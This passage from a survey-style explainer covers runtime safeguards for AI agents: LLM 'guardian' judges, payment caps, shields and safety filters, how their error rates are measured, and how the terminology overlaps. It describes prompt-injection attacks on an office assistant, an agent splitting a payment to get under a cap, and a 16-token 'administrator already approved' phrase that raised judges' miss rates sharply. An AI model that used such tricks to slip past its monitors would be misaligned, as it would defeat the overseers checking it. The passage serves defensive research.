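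The strict judge prevented most attacks, but the agent completed about 29 per cent fewer tasks. The lenient judge reduced task completion only slightly, and its effect on attacks could be due to chance. The agent was a small model that failed most tasks even without a gate, so the percentage reduction might be different for a stronger agent.

In a separate test, Ray calibrated 23 judges on short instructions, 97 of them legitimate and 35 harmful. To keep misses below 10 per cent, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, had to block 78 per cent of the legitimate instructions. To keep misses below 5 per cent, every judge had to block everything. The 5 per cent result mostly reflects the small sample, since Ray's method blocks everything when it has too few harmful examples. That limit needs at least 19, and he calibrated on only half of the 35.

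An office can avoid much of this by enforcing a stricter rule that needs no interpretation. For example, Progent could block every email to an unapproved address, regardless of the email's content. This would prevent the assistant from emailing private data to a stranger, but also from answering a new customer.

Tracking where data goes allows a less restrictive rule. Shi and colleagues describe two designs that do this. FIDES attaches confidentiality labels to data and tracks them as the agent works, but someone has to label the sources first. CaMeL derives the permitted flow of control and data from the user's request, so that untrusted text cannot redirect the program. According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful.

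Labels let people decide what is confidential before the run, when they have time to consult the file's owner. The gate then only has to read the label. The gate may still block too much, because a summary of a confidential report can inherit the report's label even if the summary contains only the date of the next meeting.

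## Guardian agents: supervision of one agent by another

A guardian agent is an agent whose task is to supervise other agents. It can be useful because confidentiality labels and payment caps cover only dangers that somebody described in advance. Suppose an invoice arrives with a new bank account number, and the office assistant proposes to pay €900 into that account. A gate that checks only the total lets the payment through because it is within the daily cap. A person reading the whole exchange might notice that the sender's address differs from the real supplier's by one letter. A guardian agent that uses a language model might notice this too, even without a rule about lookalike addresses.

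### The guardian of 2004

Researchers in medical AI were using the term "guardian agents" two decades before the research and advisory firm Gartner. Ferreira and colleagues list it among the existing names for safety monitors, and cite *Safe and Sound*, a book that John Fox and Subrata Das published in 2000. In March 2026, IT Brew, a news site for technology professionals, credited Gartner with coining the term. Gartner may have given the term its commercial meaning.

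Fox worked at a cancer research institute in London on software that helps doctors choose and carry out treatments. He told Muehlhauser in *John Fox on AI safety* that he set up a project in the early 1990s to design agents that people could trust to make decisions roughly as safely as a competent human. The overview of the book that Fox sent to colleagues describes a formal language for specifying such agents and a discussion of how they should manage hazards. It does not contain the term "guardian agent".

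The term "guardian agent" appears in Modgil and Fox's *A Guardian Agent Approach to Safety in Medical Multi-agent Systems*, which a King's College London publication list dates to a workshop in New York in July 2004. Their guardian is a specialised agent among several medical ones. It reasons about whether planned activities are safe and exchanges arguments with the other agents so that together they avoid unsafe activities.

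Modgil and Fox cite a theory of argumentation that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Some arguments attack others. In simple cases, an argument stands if nothing attacks it or if every argument attacking it has been defeated. An invented example shows how a guardian could use this:

1. The treatment agent argues for a drug because it shrinks this type of tumour.
2. The guardian objects that the drug is dangerous in combination with a heart medicine the patient takes.
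3. The heart agent replies that the patient stopped taking that medicine last month.

After step 2, nothing attacks the guardian's objection, so the case for the drug fails. Step 3 defeats the objection and restores the case.

This arrangement relies on the other agents to cooperate. If the heart agent's information is out of date, step 3 removes a valid objection. A compromised agent could invent such a reply, so a guardian for the office assistant would have to check any reply against records that the assistant cannot change.

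Fox had hoped that companies would build active safety management into their AI products. He told Muehlhauser that they had focused on winning and keeping customers instead, and that the industry would probably need regulation like that for medicines. *Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems by Shepherding a Swarm of Watchdog* (2018) proposes a related idea under another name: "watchdog AI" agents that test autonomous systems for as long as they are in use, while people direct the watchdogs as a group.

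### What Gartner means by the term

Gartner (2025) defines guardian agents as "AI-based technologies designed to support trustworthy and secure interactions with AI". The definition covers assistants that help people review content, as well as autonomous agents that carry out plans of their own and redirect or block the actions of other AI systems. Gartner distinguishes three types of use, which have very different powers over the office assistant:

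| Type | What it does | Office example | Can it stop a fraudulent payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Checks AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use | Reads a draft email to a supplier | No. It checks text, not payments |
| Monitor | Tracks actions so that a person or an AI system can follow them up | Flags a payment to a new account | Only if somebody responds before the money leaves |
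| Protector | Adjusts or blocks actions and permissions automatically | Holds the payment or withdraws access to the account | Yes, if it controls the payment and judges it correctly |

Only a protector can provide runtime enforcement. A reviewer could check a chatbot's answers without supervising an agent. A guardian agent in Gartner's sense may also include fixed rules. Avivah Litan, the Gartner analyst behind much of this work, describes guardian agents as a combination of AI capabilities and deterministic evaluations, which always give the same result for the same input.

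Litan's description in IT Brew is broader still, combining AI governance with runtime controls. Governance includes deciding which agents a company may run, what access each one has and who is responsible for it. These decisions matter because a gate can supervise only the agents connected to it, but a register of approved agents does not stop an agent from making a payment. "Guardian agent" therefore names a product category as well as a mechanism, and two products in the category may have no function in common.

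Gartner forecasts that guardian agents will make up at least 10 to 15 per cent of the agentic AI market by 2030. According to IT Brew, the firm estimates that they now account for less than 1 per cent of companies' spending on agents and expects this to reach 5 to 7 per cent by 2028. Gartner advises buyers of these products, and its webinar *CIOs, Leverage Guardian Agents for Trustworthy and Secure AI* also offers to explain how vendors must innovate to meet demand. The forecasts are evidence of commercial interest, but they don't measure how often a guardian makes the right decision.

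### How a supervising model works

XBOW, a security company, uses AI agents to attack computer systems in search of weaknesses. According to the company, a separate "Guardian Model" examines every action before it runs, scores its safety on several dimensions and blocks attacks outside the agreed scope of the test. The model also distinguishes addresses that the agent merely visits from those it is attacking. A list of permitted addresses could not do this, because an agent may be allowed to read an address but not to attack it. XBOW also instructs its agents to stay within the scope, but does not rely on those instructions being followed. This account comes from the vendor, so it is better evidence of the design than of how well the product works.

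A guardian for the office assistant could handle the suspicious invoice in four steps:

1. The assistant proposes the €900 payment, and the payment software holds it.
2. The guardian receives the office's policy, the user's request, the log of the session and the proposed payment.
3. It judges whether the user intended to pay this account and whether an outsider may have changed the details, then gives the payment a risk score of, say, 0.8.
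4. An ordinary program compares the score with a threshold of 0.5 and asks the user to confirm the account by telephone.

The result depends heavily on the information in step 2. A guardian that receives only the amount and the account number cannot notice the lookalike address. With the whole session, it can compare the new email with earlier ones, but it also reads, and may believe, whatever the attacker wrote, such as "Our finance team has already verified this change with your office". Developers could reduce this risk by having ordinary software extract a few facts for the guardian, such as the sender's domain and the date on which the account number first appeared, but the guardian may then lack a detail that matters.

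Some guardians could also read the reasoning that many language models write out before they act. If the assistant writes that it will split a €1,500 payment over two days to get around the cap, the guardian can respond before the first payment. But written reasoning may be incomplete, and a plausible but mistaken justification may persuade the guardian too, so the actions remain important evidence even when the reasoning looks harmless. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models, which the company described in July 2026, reviews the whole session instead of judging each action by itself.

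A guardian's powers determine how much damage its mistakes can do. Gartner's protectors can adjust permissions as well as block actions. An attacker who misleads a guardian may gain access to another account if the guardian can extend the assistant's permissions. If the guardian can only reduce them, the attacker can interrupt the office's work but cannot gain new access through the guardian. An interruption can still do harm, as with the half-paid conference room.

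Speed also limits where a guardian can be used. ShieldAgent, the supervising agent described in the previous section, needed at least 31 seconds to judge a recorded run, and in that time the car would travel 620 metres. A guardian this slow could review the journey afterwards, but only a much faster mechanism could stop the car before it hit the wall.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

When violations are rare, false blocks can outnumber correct ones, as in the first example of the assistant's monitor. With even rarer violations, the imbalance grows. If 10 of 10,000 actions are violations, a guardian that misses 5 per cent of violations and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of compliant actions stops, on average,

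10 × 0.95 = 9.5 violations

and

9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 compliant actions.

Only about one block in 22 is correct. The general formula for the share of correct blocks is

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*],

where *p* is the share of actions that are violations, *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false-block rate. Here *f* matters far more than *m*. Eliminating every miss would raise the share only from 4.5 to 4.8 per cent. For half of all blocks to be correct, the guardian could wrongly block no more than about one compliant action in 1,050.

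Like misses, false blocks accumulate over a task. If they occur independently, a harmless task of 50 actions has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of at least one interruption. At two minutes per block, a person would need about seven hours to review the blocks from the 10,000 actions. A reviewer who approves 21 requests for every one that deserves refusal may start approving them out of habit, including those the guardian was right to block.

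A guardian can be useful even if only a small share of its blocks are correct. Ferreira and colleagues describe three measures for monitors: safety gain, residual hazard and availability loss. In this example, these correspond roughly to the 9.5 violations that the guardian stops, the 0.5 that it misses and the 200 compliant actions that it blocks. Whether the guardian saves money depends on what each error costs. If a violation costs €2,000 and a false block costs €5 in staff time, the guardian prevents €19,000 of losses at a cost of €1,000. If a violation costs only €50, the guardian prevents just €475 of losses for the same €1,000. The break-even point is about €105 per violation.

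A second guardian can reduce one type of error at the expense of the other. The table assumes that the two have the same error rates and make their errors independently:

| Arrangement | Violations stopped, out of 10 | Compliant actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guardian | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Block if both object | 9.0 | 4 | 69% |
| Block if either objects | almost 10 | 396 | 2.5% |

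If the two guardians make errors independently, requiring both to object removes all but about four of the false blocks and lets through, on average, half a violation more. But two guardians that use the same language model will probably share many of their errors. If the second repeats half of the first one's false blocks, about 100 remain. The second guardian could examine only the actions that the first has flagged, so running it would take little compute.

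### Why test results can look better than use

About half of the recorded runs in the ShieldAgent tests were unsafe. ShieldAgent wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of the safe runs and missed about 13 per cent of the unsafe ones, so about 95 per cent of its flags would be correct at that base rate. With the same error rates, that share would be lower if fewer runs were unsafe.

Suppose instead that only 10 of 10,000 runs are unsafe and the error rates stay the same. ShieldAgent would flag about nine of the unsafe runs and 480 safe ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its flags would be correct. This is consistent with the published results. Accuracy on a balanced collection is useful for comparing two guardians, but an office also needs to know how many of its ordinary tasks each one would interrupt.

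Even the 2 per cent false-block rate in the earlier calculation may be optimistic. Ray's strict judge blocked 78 per cent of an agent's tool calls. The runs contained attacks, and a stronger judge might do better, but the result shows why a vendor's detection rate means little without the false-block rate at the same threshold.

Recorded runs can also miss safety violations that appear only when the system is running. Ferreira and colleagues cite research on perception systems in which offline tests gave a more favourable result than simulation for this reason. They describe experiments that repeat the same scenarios with and without a monitor and count both the failures it prevents and its unnecessary interventions. For a guardian, such an experiment would run the assistant in a copy of the office with no access to real money. It would show whether the assistant finishes its task after a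 block, gives up or finds another way to make the forbidden payment.

### Who checks the guardian?

A guardian agent that uses a language model has many of the weaknesses that led the office to supervise its assistant. An attacker may mislead it, and its developers may change its behaviour with an update. Gartner warns in a February 2026 market guide, quoted by IT Brew, that supervisory agents could introduce "new errors, vulnerabilities, or compliance challenges". Another agent could supervise the guardian, but that agent would need a supervisor too.

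Adding more copies of the same guardian helps little, because they tend to miss the same violations. If every copy fails to detect the same 3 per cent of violations, ten copies together still miss at least 3 per cent, and they wrongly block more permitted actions than one would.

Gartner recommends monitoring guardians in real time and keeping "immutable, timestamped logs" of what they do. One way to make a log tamper-evident is to store a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one. Anyone who alters an old entry must then recalculate every later fingerprint, and a copy of the latest fingerprint held elsewhere reveals the change. The gate, rather than the guardian, should write the entries, because a guardian that misunderstood an email would record its misunderstanding as fact. Each entry should include the information the guardian received, its verdict and what happened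 to the payment.

Logs let an investigator reconstruct a mistake and correct its cause, but they do not prevent the first fraudulent payment. They also help only if somebody reads them, and a company that has an AI system do the reading has added another supervisor.

For some rules, the chain of supervision can end with a simpler checker. Ferreira and colleagues call simplicity a key characteristic of safety monitors because it allows high reliability. A large language model lacks this simplicity. A short program outside the guardian can ensure that no payment leaves without a verdict, that the guardian never extends a permission and that the daily total stays below €1,000. Engineers can test such a program or even prove it correct. The daily cap then holds even if the guardian wrongly approves a payment. But the program cannot determine whether the guardian was right to consider an email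 harmless, because the office needs a language model for that decision.

That leaves human review for the decisions that require judgement. Litan argues in Gartner's announcement that guardian agents are necessary because people cannot keep up with fast, complex systems of agents. If so, people cannot recheck every decision a guardian makes either. They can check a sample, or supervise at a more general level. *Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems by Shepherding a Swarm of Watchdog* proposes the second approach, in which people guide a group of watchdog agents that oversee the autonomous systems.

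Sampling works poorly when violations are rare. Suppose the guardian now misses five of the ten violations. It allows about 9,800 actions, and the office checks a random 500 of them. The sample has only about a 23 per cent chance of containing any of the five missed violations, so the reviewer would usually not notice the problem.

The office could learn more by testing the guardian with known violations in a copy of the system where no money can move. A hundred such tests would clearly distinguish a guardian that misses 5 per cent of violations from one that misses half. The office would have to repeat the tests after every update to the guardian or the assistant, and write new ones as attackers change their methods.

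Choosing the tests is difficult. Fox told Muehlhauser that established safety techniques help with situations designers can anticipate, but that more general systems will face hazards designers often cannot. The office would most need a guardian agent for those hazards, but it has no examples of them to use as tests.

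## Where the names overlap and how this affects research comparison

This table compares the terms using the same six questions as the earlier comparison of an emergency brake with a payment check. The answers describe typical uses, and individual products may differ.

| Term | What does it observe? | What standard does it apply? | When does it decide? | What can it change? | How independent is it? | What does it guarantee? |
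|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitoring | Any part of the run | A formal rule, a learned pattern or none | During the run | Nothing by itself | Varies | Nothing by itself |
| Runtime verification | A trace | A formal specification | As events arrive, or later from a log | Nothing by itself | Varies | A correct verdict, if the trace is accurate |
| Runtime enforcement | Past and proposed actions | A specification | Before an action takes effect | It blocks, delays, alters or replaces actions | The monitored system must be unable to bypass it | The rule holds, if the enforcer can prevent every violation |
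| Runtime assurance | Inputs, states or proposed actions | Often a safety envelope | Ideally while the fallback can still work | It switches to a fallback, or only sounds an alarm | Usually separate from the main controller | Safety in the model, if the fallback and sensors work; nothing if it only warns |
| Safety envelope | Nothing | It is the standard | Never | Nothing | Not applicable | Nothing until a mechanism keeps the system inside it |
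| Safety filter | The state and the proposed action | A safe set | At every control step | It alters unsafe actions as little as possible | Separate from the controller, often with shared sensors | The system stays in the safe set, if the model is accurate |
| Shield | The state and the available actions | A safety property and a model of the environment | Before or just after the agent chooses | It removes or replaces actions | Separate from the learned policy | The property holds in the model, sometimes only with a stated probability |
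| Safety net | Signs that ordinary safeguards have failed | A last tolerable limit | Late | It warns or takes over | Meant to be independent | Lower risk, rarely a proof |
| Guardrail | Inputs, outputs or tool calls | Anything from an exact rule to a classifier's opinion | Before or after the model acts | Anything from a flag to a block | Sometimes shares a model with the system it checks | Exact for simple rules, statistical at best for judgements |
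| Guardian agent | Another agent's work, often a whole session | Written policy and its own judgement | Before, during or after an action | It reviews, alerts or blocks | Often uses a similar model | Usually only a measured error rate |

One system can fit several rows. Auto GCAS, which pulls a diving F-16 away from the ground, can be called both runtime assurance, a term for how it is built, and a safety net, a term for its role. Such overlaps are harmless, but readers have more trouble when they can't tell from a name which row applies.

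### Several names for one mechanism

Hobbs and colleagues write that researchers in many areas have independently reinvented runtime assurance. They list the names that each part has acquired:

| Part | Names in the literature | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| The safety mechanism, or an application of it | Safety filtering, active safety, active set invariance, sandboxing, conflict resolution, active collision avoidance, emergency braking, advanced driver assistance, constraint-based planning | The monitor, switch and braking routine |
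| The supervised controller | Advanced controller, advanced system, experimental control module, baseline controller, unverified controller, nominal controller, complex subsystem, complex controller | The driving software |
| The fallback | Recovery mechanism, recovery controller, reversionary controller, reversionary system, safety control module, verified controller, backup controller, safety remediation controller, safety controller | The braking routine |

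Some of these names are easy to misread. In this list, "baseline controller" means the complex controller, although it sounds like the simple, trusted one. "Nominal controller" means the supervised one, but "nominal" has also been used for the response to danger. *Safeguarding autonomous systems*, a review of vehicles, robots and medical systems by Müller, Jung and colleagues, describes a project on traffic circles that used "nominal evasive maneuvers" for the standard actions that get a car out of a risky situation. An engineer who combined the two vocabularies could connect the switch the wrong way round, although neither source reports this happening.

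The regions also have more than one name. Hobbs and colleagues note that other authors call the constraint set the "allowable set" or "constraint space". A backup set is the known safe region in which a fallback manoeuvre ends. In work on model-predictive control, a method that repeatedly plans a short distance ahead, it is called a "terminal feasible invariant set".

For the various names of safety monitors, the survey by Ferreira and colleagues cites works that include a 1989 paper on safety kernels and projects on an excavator, a satellite-servicing robot, a railway interlocking system and a robot that works beside people. This range suggests that the names multiplied because each team was protecting its own machine and had little reason to consult the others' vocabulary.

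Müller and colleagues also describe Hägele and Söffker's monitoring architecture for drones. Five modules monitor the drone's condition, communications, freedom of movement, system limits and safety zones. A "safety appraisal module" estimates the risk, and a "safety handling module" overrides the high-level control with fallback actions. In the terms used for the car, these are a monitor, decision logic and a fallback. A reader who knows the Simplex architecture would recognise this arrangement from a diagram but might not recognise it from the names.

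### One name for several mechanisms

In the first row of the alias table, "sandboxing" means a form of runtime assurance. Security engineers use the word for an enclosure that limits what an untrusted program can do and access. In AI research it can also mean a simulator, a supervised trial or a digital twin (a virtual model linked to real equipment by data). In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) argue that the shared name gives reviewers little basis for judging the evidence these environments produce.

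Suppose a vendor says that the office assistant "ran safely in a sandbox". Applied to the assistant, the distinctions that Singh and colleagues draw, together with the meaning in the alias table, give at least five readings:

| Meaning of "sandbox" | What happened | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | The assistant could not reach the real bank account | Whether it tried to make fraudulent payments |
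| Simulator | It handled invented invoices in a model of the office | Whether real suppliers and attackers behave like the modelled ones |
| Cyber range | Testers attacked it on an isolated network | Whether it would resist attacks they did not try |
| Regulatory sandbox | An authority supervised a limited trial | Whether anyone tested the technical controls |
| Runtime assurance | A monitor replaced its unsafe actions | How it behaves without the monitor |

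In the last sense, the term refers to a mechanism that stays in place after release. The simulator and the cyber range only produce evidence before release, so a buyer who mistook either one for this mechanism could deploy the assistant without any protection.

The term "guardrail" causes similar trouble because it doesn't specify what a tool was built to check, and a tool built for one kind of check may do badly at another. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a widely available classifier for harmful content, as a judge of agents' actions. On his own set of 60 tool calls, it flagged 85 per cent of the violations and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the compliant calls. On instructions from AgentDojo, the collection of attacks on agents described earlier, it flagged only 54 per cent of the attackers' goals, with a false-block rate of 10 per cent. Ray attributes the drop to a mismatch between the harmful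 content the classifier was built to recognise and the policies an agent can break.

### Names that slide between a part and the whole

Some terms refer to a limit in one paper, a device in another and a complete architecture in a third. "Active set invariance" originally meant a property of a region and later came to mean the mechanism that maintains it. "Emergency braking" can mean either the intervention or the system that decides when to brake.

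"Monitor" is the most troublesome example because almost every paper uses it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor that watches the system and a separate backup controller that takes over. The safety monitors that Ferreira and colleagues survey check safety properties and also trigger the corrective action. Suppose the car's monitor detects 99 per cent of dangerous approaches to a wall, and the braking routine prevents a collision in 90 per cent of the cases it receives. Together they prevent about 89 per cent of collisions. Two papers could therefore correctly report the monitor's success rate for the same car as 99 per cent and 89 per cent, depending on whether they count braking as part of the monitor.

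The term "shield" has widened in the same way, beyond the precomputed enforcers described earlier. Hobbs and colleagues treat shielding as runtime assurance applied to reinforcement learning, so a simple switch to a backup controller would count as a shield. Such a switch is not guaranteed to be maximally permissive, meaning that it may forbid more than what could lead to a violation.

### When separate names are useful

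Hobbs and colleagues attribute part of the variety in names to differences in purpose, as with recovery and reversionary controllers. This is a good reason for some of the names. A design team can tell from "safety net" that other safeguards must do the routine work. A driver can tell what the car is about to do from "emergency braking", but not from "runtime assurance".

A single name for all these mechanisms would also hide differences in how they are built. A reference governor, for example, changes the target that a controller receives instead of the command it sends out. In the car, a governor might lower the target speed from 20 to 15 metres per second before the driving software receives it, whereas a safety filter would correct the software's braking command afterwards. If the software did not follow its target, the governor would not help. Hobbs and colleagues therefore exclude governors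 from their definition of runtime assurance, although governors also aim to keep a system safe.

The defence works only if readers know what purpose a name is meant to convey. The alias list gives both "recovery controller" and "reversionary controller" as names for the backup controller, even though the same authors explain that a recovery controller hands control back and a reversionary controller finishes the task. A paper that uses either name still has to describe what happens after the takeover.

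### Literature searches that depend on one vocabulary

A review finds only papers that match its search terms. Müller and colleagues searched two databases for variations on "autonomy* AND safe*", for publications from January 2016 to 7 April 2020. They searched only titles and metadata, to avoid large numbers of irrelevant results, and found 204 publications, of which they discuss 40. Such a search would find a paper called "Shielding by bounded look-ahead" or "Enforcing policies with edit automata" only if its metadata contained the search terms.

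Singh and colleagues searched more broadly. They combined a term for the AI system with one for the test environment and one for assurance or deployment, and tried alternatives such as "testbed", "cyber range" and "digital twin". They also followed references back to older work, and did not require foundational security and legal sources to contain modern AI terms. Their final list has 169 sources. The broader search suits a field with many vocabularies, but it takes more work and relies more on the reviewers' judgement.

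Neither review measured how much relevant work its search terms missed. The remark about independent reinvention supports the plausible inference that teams overlook equivalent mechanisms because of their names, but no count backs it up. Reviewers could easily test it by running the same search twice, once with their own field's terms and once with the alias list added, and reporting how many relevant papers only the second search found.

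### Scores that share a label

Even researchers who find each other's work may be unable to compare their results. Suppose a guard for the assistant misses 5 per cent of violating actions, and an attacker gets the assistant to attempt ten violations. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Two studies could test the same guard against the same attacker, with one reporting a miss rate of 5 per cent per action and the other a failure rate of 40 per cent per task. If both studies used the term "miss rate", the guard would look eight times better in the first.

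The conversion depends on how often the assistant attempts a violation. Ray gives a general formula for *H* proposed actions, each of which independently has a probability *q* of being a violation, with a miss rate of β:

*P*(at least one miss) = 1 − (1 − *q*β)^*H*.

If only one proposal in ten is a violation, the chance over ten proposals falls from 40 to about 5 per cent.

The chance that at least one of ten attempts gets past the guard also depends on whether its failures are independent. A guard that does not recognise a project's code name as confidential will miss all ten emails that use it. If every failure is of this kind, the ten attempts succeed or fail together and the chance remains 5 per cent. With other patterns of failure, it could be as high as 50 per cent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do even better, because the miss rate then rises from one attempt to the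 next.

In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues list eleven measures that researchers use for detectors, and warn that accuracy can be misleading when one type of case is rare. If 20 of the assistant's 10,000 monthly actions are violations, a monitor that flags nothing is 99.8 per cent accurate. They also report that experimental results conflict and that there is no settled way to evaluate monitors, so the difficulty of comparing results is better documented than the problem of missed literature. In a benchmark that some of the same researchers published in 2021, several detection methods performed unsatisfactorily despite good results in the original papers.

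### Ray's tests on fixed data

Ray's 2026 experiments show how much a score can change while its name stays the same. He had 23 language-model judges rate the same 132 short instructions from AgentDojo and calculated each judge's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful instruction a higher risk score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. The AUC is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge.

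The judges scored between 0.66 and 0.86, but the data could barely support a ranking. Ray compared 22 judges with Gemma-2-9B, which scored 0.81, and found none demonstrably better. Only Llama-3.1-8B was demonstrably worse, and only under one of two statistical corrections. He also could not show that any two judges were practically equal. He estimates that detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 270 to 2,000 instructions, depending on the judges.

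The same models scored differently on other collections. InjecAgent contains instructions that attackers plant in tool results, and AgentHarm contains openly harmful tasks.

| Judge | Ray's 60 tool calls | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.998 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

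The smallest judge's results look excellent in one column and mediocre in another. Ray presents these figures as descriptive only, and the InjecAgent test had just 17 compliant instructions. Still, readers would learn very little from a paper that reported "an AUC of 0.92" without naming the collection.

An AUC also averages over every threshold, whereas a gate uses only one. Three of the judges had almost the same AUC on AgentDojo, about 0.81, but their curves differed visibly at low false-block rates, where an office would want to operate.

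The labels are another problem. Ray counted AgentDojo's attack goals as violations because of where they came from, although several look harmless on their own. Models from seven vendors agreed with one another more than with these labels. The models may therefore appear to judge poorly partly because the question they were asked differs from the one used to assign the labels. Ray says that his data do not prove this, since the models could also share blind spots.

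A small change in wording affected miss rates more than most differences between judges did. Ray added a 16-token phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, and kept the blocking threshold at 0.5. Eight of the 11 judges tested missed significantly more violations, with miss rates rising by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate rose from 23 to 80 per cent. The results for the other three judges were inconclusive. A miss rate measured on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to how the same judge will perform when an attacker can add a sentence.

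### What changes when the gate is running

All these scores come from fixed text, so no judge's decision affected what happened next. In real use, a block can change what the agent does. If a gate refuses a €900 payment to a suspicious account, the agent may give up, ask the user or try two payments of €450.

Ray illustrates the difference with a small invented model in which a blocked agent makes a second proposal, which always receives the same low risk score. The true chance that this second proposal is a violation is 60 per cent if the gate has just blocked a high-scoring proposal, and 2 per cent if it has just blocked a low-scoring one. To keep the chance of an unsafe run at 5 per cent, a gate that remembers the first proposal has to block an average of 0.55 compliant actions per run. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number has to block 0.86, and a gate with a fixed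 threshold has to block 1.14. Static scores could not reveal this advantage of memory, because they do not show how the agent reacts to a block.

The live AgentDojo runs described earlier compared no gate with a strict and a lenient judge. Ray then repeated 389 of the attack scenarios under each condition and matched them case by case:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded only without the gate | 34 | 29 |
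| Attacks that succeeded only with the gate | 5 | 22 |
| Net reduction | 29 | 7 |

Comparing totals for the lenient judge would show seven fewer successful attacks and hide the 22 new ones. Ray takes the new attacks as proof that blocking changes an agent's later behaviour, but some may be due to chance. Across the same 389 scenarios without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded in his first round and 38 in the second, although he had changed nothing on purpose. Such variation could largely explain the lenient judge's nearly balanced 29 and 22, but the strict judge's 34 and 5 are much harder to explain this way.

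The live runs also showed that a gate can reduce task completion, which attack statistics don't measure. In the office-work scenarios, none of the 560 attacks succeeded even without a gate. The strict judge still blocked 85 per cent of the tool calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent.

In these runs, a good score on fixed data did not ensure a good result, so such a score cannot replace a live test. Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge in the fixed tests, blocked 35 per cent of calls in the banking scenarios at the lowest of three thresholds. Successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, which could be chance, and task completion fell from 41 to 33 per cent. The strict judge, a smaller model that could barely tell a user's instruction from an attacker's, stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. Because Ray used different thresholds for the two models,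 the results do not show which is the better judge.

AgentDojo records whether an attack succeeded over a whole run, but not which tool call was the violation. If researchers applied that label to every call in the run, they would mark harmless steps, such as opening the inbox, as violations. Ray therefore did not calculate per-call scores from his live runs. Any study that calculates such scores should explain how it labelled the individual calls.

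### Unfamiliar inputs or actual errors?

In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues advise judging image monitors by how well they detect the model's wrong predictions. Much of the field instead tests whether monitors detect unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution", inputs. Four of the survey's five authors had challenged that practice in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Joris Guérin et al., 2023), arguing that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is ambiguous.

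The choice can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a car's vision system classifies 1,000 images, of which 900 resemble its training data and 100 show heavy fog. It misclassifies 45 of the familiar images and 40 of the foggy ones. Detector A flags exactly the foggy images. Detector B flags 65 of the errors, 35 of them on foggy images, and 40 correct predictions, 10 of them on foggy images.

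| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images caught | 100 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Familiar images wrongly flagged | 0 of 900 | 60 of 900 |
| Wrong predictions caught | 40 of 85 | 65 of 85 |
| Correct predictions wrongly flagged | 60 of 915 | 40 of 915 |

Detector A is perfect by the first standard, but B is clearly better by the second. Ferreira and colleagues point out that both tests can use the same images, because only the labels change. Two papers could therefore report a "detection rate" on the same public dataset but measure different things.

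According to the survey, most detectors of unfamiliar inputs in the 2021 benchmark missed many of the model's actual failures and flagged many inputs the model handled correctly. Methods that rely on the model's confidence scores also appear to be worse at finding real errors than at spotting new categories or altered images.

The older approach still has uses. A detector that looks only at inputs does not depend on a particular model, so engineers can develop it separately. Ferreira and colleagues consider such detectors effective when developers have clearly defined the operating conditions and the model is reliably free of errors within them. A test based on errors would also count a correct answer on a strange image as a success, even though the answer may be luck. The survey keeps the categories of unfamiliar input for designing tests, since a monitor may catch errors in fog but miss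 them on images altered by an attacker.

The case for testing on errors is persuasive, and the survey cites several other research groups that agree. But the survey does not independently confirm the 2023 paper, since it has largely the same authors, two of whom also worked on the 2021 benchmark. Error detection is also not the final measure of safety. A monitor could score well by catching every error like mistaking a tree for a street lamp, which may not change what the car does, even if it caught no errors like missing a pedestrian, which can kill someone.

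### Proposals for a common vocabulary

Several groups have tried to replace the inherited names with categories based on function. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski and colleagues (2023) sort methods by how they change an agent's action. Action masking removes unsafe choices beforehand, action replacement substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one, and action projection moves the proposed action to the nearest safe one. These categories don't line up with the older names. A pre-shield masks actions, a post-shield and a Simplex switch both replace them, and a control-barrier filter projects them. The categories clearly describe what a mechanism can change, but they don't cover its independence or its role as a last resort. They also apply only to methods with hard guarantees, which excludes a language model that judges emails.

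In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024) propose that name for a wide range of methods in control engineering and robotics. They describe each method by its fallback, its monitor and how it intervenes. This makes it easier to see when two designs differ in only one part, and to combine the monitor of one with the fallback of another. The scheme suits the car but fits the assistant less well, because there may be no safe fallback for a half-finished booking and no safe set for the meaning of an email.

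*A Taxonomy for Classifying Runtime Verification Tools* (Falcone, Krstić and colleagues, 2021) compares tools by features such as the specification language, the kind of trace, how the monitor is attached to the system and how it reacts. The taxonomy can separate a tool that only reports from one that intervenes, even when both have "verification" in their names. It does not assess whether a reaction keeps a physical system safe.

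Ray sorts guardrails for agents by the kind of guarantee available to them. He places AgentSpec and Progent, which apply written rules to tool calls, with mechanisms that can enforce a rule exactly. He places ShieldAgent, which weighs rules and estimates probabilities, with fallible judges. This distinction is useful because the word "guardrail" covers both kinds. The placement holds only under its assumptions, though. For example, an AgentSpec rule that depends on whether a payee is a family member is only as exact as the program that checks this.

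None of these schemes covers the whole field, and a universal one may not be possible. Müller and colleagues found no single architecture that meets the relevant safety requirements across vehicles, robots and medical systems, and they leave open whether one could exist. Authors could instead keep the name their readers know and add the facts needed for comparison.

### What a study should report

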